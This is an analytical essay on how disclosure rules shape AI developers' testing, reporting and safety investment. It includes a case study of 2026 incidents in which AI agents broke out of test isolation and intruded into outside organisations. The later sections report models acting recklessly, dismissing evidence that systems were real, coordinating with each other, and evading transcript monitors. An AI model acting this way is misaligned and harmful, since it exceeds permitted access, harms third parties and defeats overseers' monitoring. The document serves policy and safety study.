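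An evaluation record usually shows rivals how capable a model is without giving them the means to match it. It therefore resembles the public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model more than the shared discoveries in Gan's.

Tests for dangerous abilities are partly tests of general ability. A high score for breaking into computers suggests the model is also good at writing software, and a transcript in which it plans a long laboratory experiment suggests it could help with legitimate research. Test records may also include the tools and instructions that got the best results from the model. With enough transcripts, a rival could train its own model to imitate the answers.

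Incident reports can also reveal some of what a model can do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who read about it learned something about the agents' abilities. But an incident report covers one event, while a full set of records might reveal a model's abilities across many fields before its release.

Such a leak is most likely to speed up a race when two developers are close, the winner expects a large and lasting advantage, and one of them learns from the record that its lead is smaller than it thought. A leak that helps the weaker developer catch up can also speed up the race.

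The same kind of information can calm a race if a developer had wrongly feared that it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the developer might then stop cutting corners to catch up. Designers of a sharing rule can't count on this, because the record might just as easily confirm the developer's fears.

Developers can remove much of the capability information and still share what rivals need for safety. In the pathogen example, a rival could test its own model with the six successful attacks without seeing the first model's answers. To check that the developer had kept a promise to test thoroughly, the rival would need to know how many attacks the developer tried, how skilled the attackers were and whether an independent inspector had confirmed the work. It wouldn't need the model's biology scores. The developer could release the remaining transcripts after the model went on sale,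 when rivals could measure most of its abilities.

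## How a duty to report changes the search for failures

A developer can share only the failures it finds, and it decides how hard to look. Padilla and Pagano's model does not include this problem, because a bank learns of a default whether it wants to or not. An AI developer can avoid learning about flaws by running fewer tests, and it may do so if it must report every flaw it finds and each report drives away customers or raises its insurance premium.

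### When a test is worth running

In a hypothetical example, a test costs a developer 1 and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw before release saves the developer 50 on average, but the developer must report any flaw it finds, and reporting costs it 30. The test is then worth 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2, which is more than it costs. If reporting costs 45, the test is worth only 0.1 × (50 − 45) = 0.5, so the developer skips it and releases the model without finding or reporting any flaw the test would have caught.

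The 50 leaves out harm to bystanders, so the developer may skip a test that would save other people far more than it costs.

With incident-only sharing, the developer doesn't have to report a flaw it fixes before release. The test is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, and a heavier penalty for incidents makes the test worth more. Incident-only sharing loses this advantage over full-record sharing once the model is in use. A developer that searches its old logs for a break-in by its own agents may find something it has to report, and by then it can't undo the harm.

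### What a safe harbour gives and takes away

If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting from 45 to 20, the test is worth 3 and the developer runs it. But the safe harbour also gives the developer less reason to prevent the flaw.

Suppose that one model in ten has the flaw, that the test always finds it, and that more careful training would cost 1.5 and halve the chance of the flaw. Suppose also that half of the 50 comes from worse terms from customers and insurers after an incident. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice under each rule.

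| Rule | Cost of reporting a flaw | Cost of releasing a flaw | What the developer does | Chance that the released model has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | 45 | 50 | Trains carefully, doesn't test | 5% |
| Safe harbour for flaws found in tests | 20 | 50 | Tests, doesn't train carefully | 0% |
| Safe harbour for test findings and incidents | 20 | 25 | Neither | 10% |

The narrower safe harbour makes the public safer here, although the developer stops training carefully. Real tests miss some flaws, so losing careful training would matter more in practice. The broader safe harbour removes the penalty that makes incident-only sharing work, and the outcome is worse than with no safe harbour. A safe harbour therefore works best if it forgives what a developer finds in its own tests but keeps most of the penalty for harm to other people.

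### Why voluntary disclosure can lead to more testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Suppose testing is free and buyers know it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they know, buyers can infer that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality, and they have no reason to assume the worst.

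Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can each pay to learn how much harm their product causes. Some firms skip testing solely because of the cost. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad results stays silent, and customers are suspicious of it and of firms that never tested, because they can't tell them apart. Testing is therefore worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can publish good results and hide bad ones, and because having nothing to publish hurts its sales.

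In two of their examples, 90% of customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. Testing costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. The harm to a customer is either 4 or 6, and the examples differ only in the odds of each.

| | Harm is usually low (80% chance of 4) | Harm is usually high (25% chance of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
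| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |

When harm is usually low, firms with cheap tests run them under either rule. Mandatory disclosure is then better because it stops customers from buying products whose harm to them exceeds the products' value. When harm is usually high, a mandatory rule reduces the value of a test below 0.2, so no firm tests. Under a voluntary rule, half the firms test, and those with safer products can sell them to more people. The gain is small, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

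The comparison has the same result if firms are liable only for negligence, because careful firms pay no damages. If firms must compensate every victim, however careful they were, customers no longer mind the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. This is unlikely to settle whether a disclosure rule matters for AI, since a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and most of the victims may not be its customers.

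In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can learn how dangerous a product is but can't make it safer. An AI developer can often fix the problems it finds, so it has a reason to test whatever the reporting rule. A duty to report is therefore most likely to deter tests for problems the developer doesn't know how to fix. Tests for deception may be among these, because a bad result could force the developer to choose between publishing the result and abandoning the model.

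Other economists reach different conclusions about which rule is better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some information only lets its owner learn early what everyone will soon know, so gathering it is wasteful. In an early version of a paper on bargaining, Schweizer (2015) describes one kind of information gathering that voluntary disclosure encourages less than mandatory disclosure does. These results limit the claim that reporting duties discourage testing, but safety tests seldom produce information that is useful only for being early, because the developer can act on the results.

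### Whether ignorance is an excuse

A developer that has found a flaw can also break the rule and say nothing. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, study this choice in a model of two firms with connected computer systems, so that a breach at one can spread to the other. Reporting a breach lets an authority advise the other firm, but it costs the reporting firm *q* in paperwork and reputation. An auditor inspects with probability *a*. A firm with an unreported breach then pays *q* anyway, plus a fine *S*. It reports only if

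q ≤ a × (q + S), or a ≥ q / (q + S).

Without audits, no firm reports a breach if reporting costs it anything. If reporting costs 45 and the fine is 100, the chance of an audit must be at least 31% before a firm will report. A safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting to 20 lowers this minimum to 17%, so the regulator needs about half as many audits.

The auditor can't tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. This penalizes honest firms with imperfect monitoring, but it also gives them a reason to look for breaches. In the testing example with a reporting cost of 45, suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of catching a flaw before it does harm, and that getting caught costs the developer 100 in fines and bad publicity. A flaw the developer misses then costs it 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average. The test is worth 0.1 × (60 − 45) = 1.5, and the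 developer runs it.

A duty to report can also make firms search too much. In another model, from Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms divide their security budget between preventing and detecting breaches. Firms with a duty to report overspend on detection and underspend on prevention. An AI developer might likewise assign too many engineers to monitoring logs and too few to building safeguards. But depending on how the authority enforces the duty, firms may instead shift their priorities from detection to prevention.

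If firms can safely claim ignorance, tougher enforcement of a duty to report may lead them to search less for failures. In *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) model a firm that risks a fine only when it conceals what it has learned. Stricter enforcement makes the firm report less selectively but also search less. In a working version of the paper, they show that a higher chance of detection may not help even when the extra monitoring is free, and that the best policy may tolerate some concealment.

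Even with audits, Laube and Böhme find that a reporting law lowers total costs only in some circumstances. It helps most when breaches spread easily between firms, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches and the authority gives useful advice. Very frequent audits can push firms to overspend on security. Laube and Böhme get these results even though they assume that an audit finds every breach, which no audit of an AI model could be guaranteed to do.

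### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses the following year. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, to run the system. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all send reports. NASA removes their names before sharing the reports.

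The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, but it can still investigate if it learns of the event in another way. If it then finds a violation, it waives any fine or suspension as long as the person reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has no other violation in the past five years. The violation can still go on the person's record. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that suggests someone isn't competent to fly. Because it excludes accidents, it resembles the narrower safe harbour in the first table, which removes the penalty for early warnings but keeps it for harm.

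According to Wei and Heim, NASA's reporting system has received more than two million reports, some of them about hazards that no other source had revealed. This is good evidence that limited immunity gets people to report. It is much harder to show that the reports prevented accidents, and nobody appears to have isolated the system's effect. US airlines became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved too. The system also covered the whole country from the start, so researchers have no similar group of pilots without it for comparison.

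US railways tried to copy the system, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some of those left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because these companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details.

A pilot who reports a mistake also risks less than a company does, because the report protects the pilot's own licence and reveals few of the airline's secrets. The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer match for AI developers. An airline can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to fix a flaw, as well as report it, to earn leniency.

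Employees of AI companies could also report incidents directly. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper. When several people can report the same event, a manager can't easily keep it quiet. Legal protection seems to matter to people deciding whether to report. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

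### What data-breach laws changed

California has required companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen since 2003, and every other US state later passed a similar law. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare those with a law to those still without one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti made this comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Their earlier estimate, based on fewer years of data, was under 2%.

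Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) suggests that the effect of a reporting law depends on who receives the report. Requiring companies to tell only their customers had little effect on complaints of identity theft, but complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies also had to notify the state's attorney general, who can take them to court. Kesari also found that complaints rose by about 4% under laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches. People may stop reading warnings when they get too many, which supports a threshold for public notices about AI incidents.

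These studies measure harm, which can fall without any extra effort by companies, because people who learn of a breach can freeze their credit files or change their passwords. The complaints are also an imperfect count, because a notice may prompt complaints from victims who would otherwise never have noticed the theft.

Evidence on security investment itself is thinner. Companies have a financial reason to prevent breaches, since Cavusoglu and colleagues found that market value fell by an average of 2.1% within two days of a company announcing one, according to Laube and Böhme. In interviews published in 2007 by a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, security chiefs said the laws had drawn executives' attention to security and encouraged encryption. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) tracked which versions of web-server software US organisations ran and found that California's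 law led to only slightly newer software. I therefore expect a notification duty alone to raise safety investment modestly at most.

None of these studies measured whether companies looked less hard for breaches once they had to report them. That would be difficult to measure, because a breach that nobody notices doesn't appear in any data.

### Keeping developers looking

A developer that must hand over its full evaluation records can make them look better by testing less. In the pathogen example, 400 attacks produced six successes. With 200 similar attacks, the developer would have expected about three, and a reader who counted only the successes might think the model was twice as safe.

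A rule can prevent this by specifying the tests, including how many attacks the developer must try and how skilled the attackers must be. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mandatory disclosure would not harm testing if the government could control testing perfectly. But their examples show how much required tests can miss. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for poisonous smoke. An AI developer could likewise run only the required biology tests.

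Letting developers choose their own tests also has a drawback. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to choose a simple pass-or-fail test. They also find that a regulator could get better information and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass.

Outsiders can search for failures that the developer chooses not to look for. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying researchers who find safety flaws in released systems, as software companies already do for security bugs. Rivals may search even harder, since they gain if a competitor's product fails. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (2015), Plambeck and Taylor show that tests by a regulator can discourage rivals from testing and even reduce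 firms' efforts to comply. They think a regulator that only checks rivals' evidence works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and good products. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well, although a rival can usually test only products already on sale.

A developer can also run every test but write less down. In 2014 the US road-safety regulator released a 2008 presentation in which General Motors told employees to avoid 69 words in reports, including "defect" and "dangerous". Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research that found companies sometimes keep fewer records because they fear opponents will use the records in court.

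Automatic logs help with this if the developer must keep them for a fixed period and a missing log counts against the developer. Avin and colleagues wanted common standards for such records so that outside auditors would have something to examine. Logs would preserve all 400 attacks and the model's answers, but they can't record tests that nobody ran or what the engineers said to each other about the results.

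Incident-only sharing tempts developers to understate how serious an event was. Most events are minor. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so changing even a few labels could remove much of what a serious-incident rule is meant to catch. The legal definition of an incident may also encourage this. Kesari found that where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

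When the road-safety regulator's rules on safety defects were vague, US carmakers denied that faults existed or affected safety. One carmaker later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied, according to Wei and Heim. Banks that altered their customers' credit ratings before sharing them had a similar motive.

Reporting thresholds are harder to dispute when they are based on observable events. An engineer can argue about whether a break-in was "serious", but less easily about whether an agent entered a computer outside the company. Someone other than the developer can also check this against the logs. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate or fine airlines, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Companies can therefore help it find the cause with less fear that its report will be used against them, while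 victims can still sue using other evidence.

Such investigators usually arrive after someone has noticed a failure, so they do little to make up for tests that developers never ran. If they also sampled logs at random, a developer that hadn't looked for failures could no longer assume that nobody else would find them.

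## What developers did after one another's disclosures in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and it found that its models had broken into three other organisations. This is the clearest known case of one AI developer's disclosure leading a rival to do safety work. By mid-September, Meta and Google had admitted to similar incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training. It is much harder to tell how much the disclosures contributed to these later actions.

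### What prompted each disclosure

| Developer | Incident | How the developer probably found out | What came before its public statement | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into Hugging Face in July | Its own security alert | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations, starting in April | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Its own review | 30 July |
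| Meta | A model broke into another company | A notice from its testing company | A press report | 5 August |
| Google | A model broke into three companies in May | A notice from the same testing company | A press report | 18 September |

OpenAI had little chance of keeping its incident quiet. According to the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly named the source. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

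Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the company's review. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents on 24 July. In total it reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Anthropic published its findings even though the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

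Irregular also tested models for Meta and Google. It told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the fault before Anthropic's review. Meta and Google therefore probably learned of their own incidents because of that review, which Anthropic had carried out because of OpenAI. The news seems to have reached them through Irregular, the supplier they shared, without any formal exchange between the developers.

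Neither company told the public straight away. Mann broke the Meta story for The Information in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta then confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular and said the model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. Meta declined to give NPR (2026) more details about what the model had done.

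Google confirmed its case about seven weeks after Irregular's notice, following a Wall Street Journal report. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google had made sure the three companies knew, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its model had stopped itself and its safety checks had worked. The model had still entered three companies' systems without permission. For those seven weeks, Google could deal with the fault without a reaction from customers or investors.

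### What a rival could learn at each stage

OpenAI released information gradually. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July, corrected and extended them on 28 July, and named its outside investigators on 29 July. On 5 August, its researchers gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on how the agents had communicated. On 26 August, it published a 37-page technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, released a 91-page analysis on the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

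Anthropic started its search after only the first notice, five weeks before the technical report came out. It wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic found that the tests Irregular built had never been properly isolated, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of their isolation. A brief notice can therefore be useful even to a developer that doesn't have exactly the same problem. Drug companies similarly reacted to short announcements of a competitor's failed trial.

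Details that OpenAI later made public about the Hugging Face incident helped Anthropic build simulations that drew on it, and Anthropic ran several of its models through them. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked simulated outside systems, while the released models Anthropic tested didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

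Quick disclosure could also mislead other developers. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew much of that account in September. Anthropic's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly, and that the company shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A rival that read only the July account might have checked its network settings and paid too little attention to how its models behaved.

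Anthropic also published a transcript of the incident that concerned it most, so that others could build on its analysis. This is close to sharing the full record of a single event, but it isn't clear whether any rival has used the transcript. In July Anthropic had said it couldn't yet release more transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations.

### What outside evaluators saw

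METR and Redwood saw more of OpenAI's records than its rivals did. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent only six days in total at OpenAI's premises, according to the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

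*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators would examine, 7 to 13 July. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. The outside investigation mostly covered what the agents did, so the public relies more on OpenAI's own account to learn why the company missed the warnings.

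Anthropic gave METR broader terms. Their agreement, announced in September, initially ran for eight weeks, covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, and found no other cases as serious as these four.

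Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to hand them over to METR, so the discovery didn't depend on METR reading anything. This is a small piece of evidence that sharing full records can make a developer search them more thoroughly. A developer that had to report only the incidents it knew about would have had no reason to assemble the rest of its records.

Abdullahi (2026) reported on 16 October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that Anthropic had gone further and opened its internal systems to METR's researchers. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who valued near-miss reports highly, thinks the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks get teams of resident examiners.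 Rivals still don't receive the records under this arrangement.

### The safety work that followed

| When | Developer | Safety work | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy; froze changes to its training environments for about a month | More capable models; faults in the environments |
| From late July | OpenAI | Restricted risky research workloads; paused some training for two weeks; held back its largest planned training run; moved staff to safety and security; expanded monitoring | The Hugging Face incident; the abilities of Astra, its next model |
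| Late July | Anthropic | Reviewed 141,006 test runs; halted cybersecurity evaluations | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own findings |
| August | Anthropic | Paused riskier training environments for several weeks; built monitors that block escapes in real time; strengthened isolation; set rules for outside testers | Its own incidents; OpenAI's disclosure |
| August and September | Anthropic | Searched 481 million transcripts | The fourth incident |
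| By September | Google | Worked with its testing company on changes to the tests | Its own incidents |

The training that both companies paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Neither company said how much money its response cost. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their outputs. The figure leaves out everything OpenAI doesn't monitor, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's statement that 6% of its computing power for research and development goes to safety.

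OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this was an easy test. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But its monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the events as not real. New spending can therefore leave a serious gap that outsiders would not see in a list of what the company had bought.

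Some of the work also protected rivals. Irregular told ETV Bharat that it had fixed all the problems it knew of, which should make its tests safer for every developer that uses them. Anthropic also asked everyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to follow its new rules. They must check that a test is sealed before it starts, tell the model what it may touch, and stop any run that breaks those limits. A testing company that adopts these rules for Anthropic may well use them for other clients. Meta and Google could free-ride on Anthropic's effort, though there is no sign so far that either has cut its own spending.

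### How much the disclosures caused

There is good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's search. Anthropic says so itself, it acted within two days, and the incidents it found had gone unnoticed for months. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic had some interest in mentioning OpenAI, because the comparison let it argue that its own incidents were less alarming, but that gave it no reason to invent the cause of its search.

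The disclosure also influenced what Anthropic spent money on. Anthropic says it had relied mainly on each test being set up correctly, and that OpenAI's case showed it also needed to strengthen the isolation itself. Strengthening the isolation goes beyond repairing the fault Anthropic had found.

Most of Anthropic's other changes responded to its own incidents. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it might have found those incidents later, for example through an outside review, and then had to make many of the same repairs. In that case, the disclosure brought the spending forward without adding much to the total. Anthropic also had to deal with a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August that its model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a separate test.

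OpenAI attributes its response to its own incident and to evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. It does not cite a rival's disclosure as a reason. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might reach that level, and immediately extended its monitoring of the model. It would presumably have had to spend more on security for Astra even without the Hugging Face incident.

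Observers can easily give a disclosure too much credit, as Anthropic's earlier spending also shows. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move of 150 engineers as part of the company's response to the summer's incidents. But Anthropic dates the effort to early April, more than three months before OpenAI's announcement, and says that most teams had met its goals by early summer. Like Anthropic, METR increased its security spending for reasons that didn't involve a rival's disclosure. Attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, and METR (2026) says it spent more because it considered both events near misses.

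Politicians were also pressing for action. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta calling for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose. Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August and again on 2 September. In the second letter, he asked whether Anthropic would follow OpenAI, which had published a full technical report and held back its largest training run. One developer's detailed disclosure can make another's short one look inadequate. Anthropic published its long assessment a week after the second letter, but it had promised more analysis before that letter arrived, so the letter may have made little difference. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to reassure investors.

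OpenAI and Anthropic probably each paused training because of what they had found in their own systems, rather than because the other had paused. Nolan (2026) calls Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause, after OpenAI. But Anthropic must have stopped before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, because by 31 August it had already paused for several weeks and resumed most of the affected training. Anthropic could have guessed that OpenAI was slowing down, since OpenAI had said in July that its new controls would slow its research.

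### Why the events can't rank the degrees of sharing

A researcher would need to compare developers under different sharing rules to find out whether full records lead to more safety investment than incident reports do. These four faced much the same rules and heard the same news at about the same time. They chose to disclose different amounts, but comparing them on that basis wouldn't answer the question. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most and also reported the most safety work, perhaps because a company that says little about an incident also says little about its repairs. Meta may have spent a great deal without announcing it.

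OpenAI's gradual release of information isn't a fair comparison of the short notice and the technical report either. The notice came first, when Anthropic hadn't found anything yet. The report came out five days before Anthropic described its changes, most of which it must have started before then. It's impossible to tell from one sequence of events whether getting the report first would have made Anthropic search faster or led it to look for the wrong fault.

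The events are also very weak evidence about the disciplinary effect, because all the incidents in the table at the start of this section happened before OpenAI's disclosure. It would be more informative to know whether developers have since run their tests more carefully, now that OpenAI has promised to publish cases within days and reporters have exposed two companies that stayed silent. Outsiders would need the records of those tests to find out.
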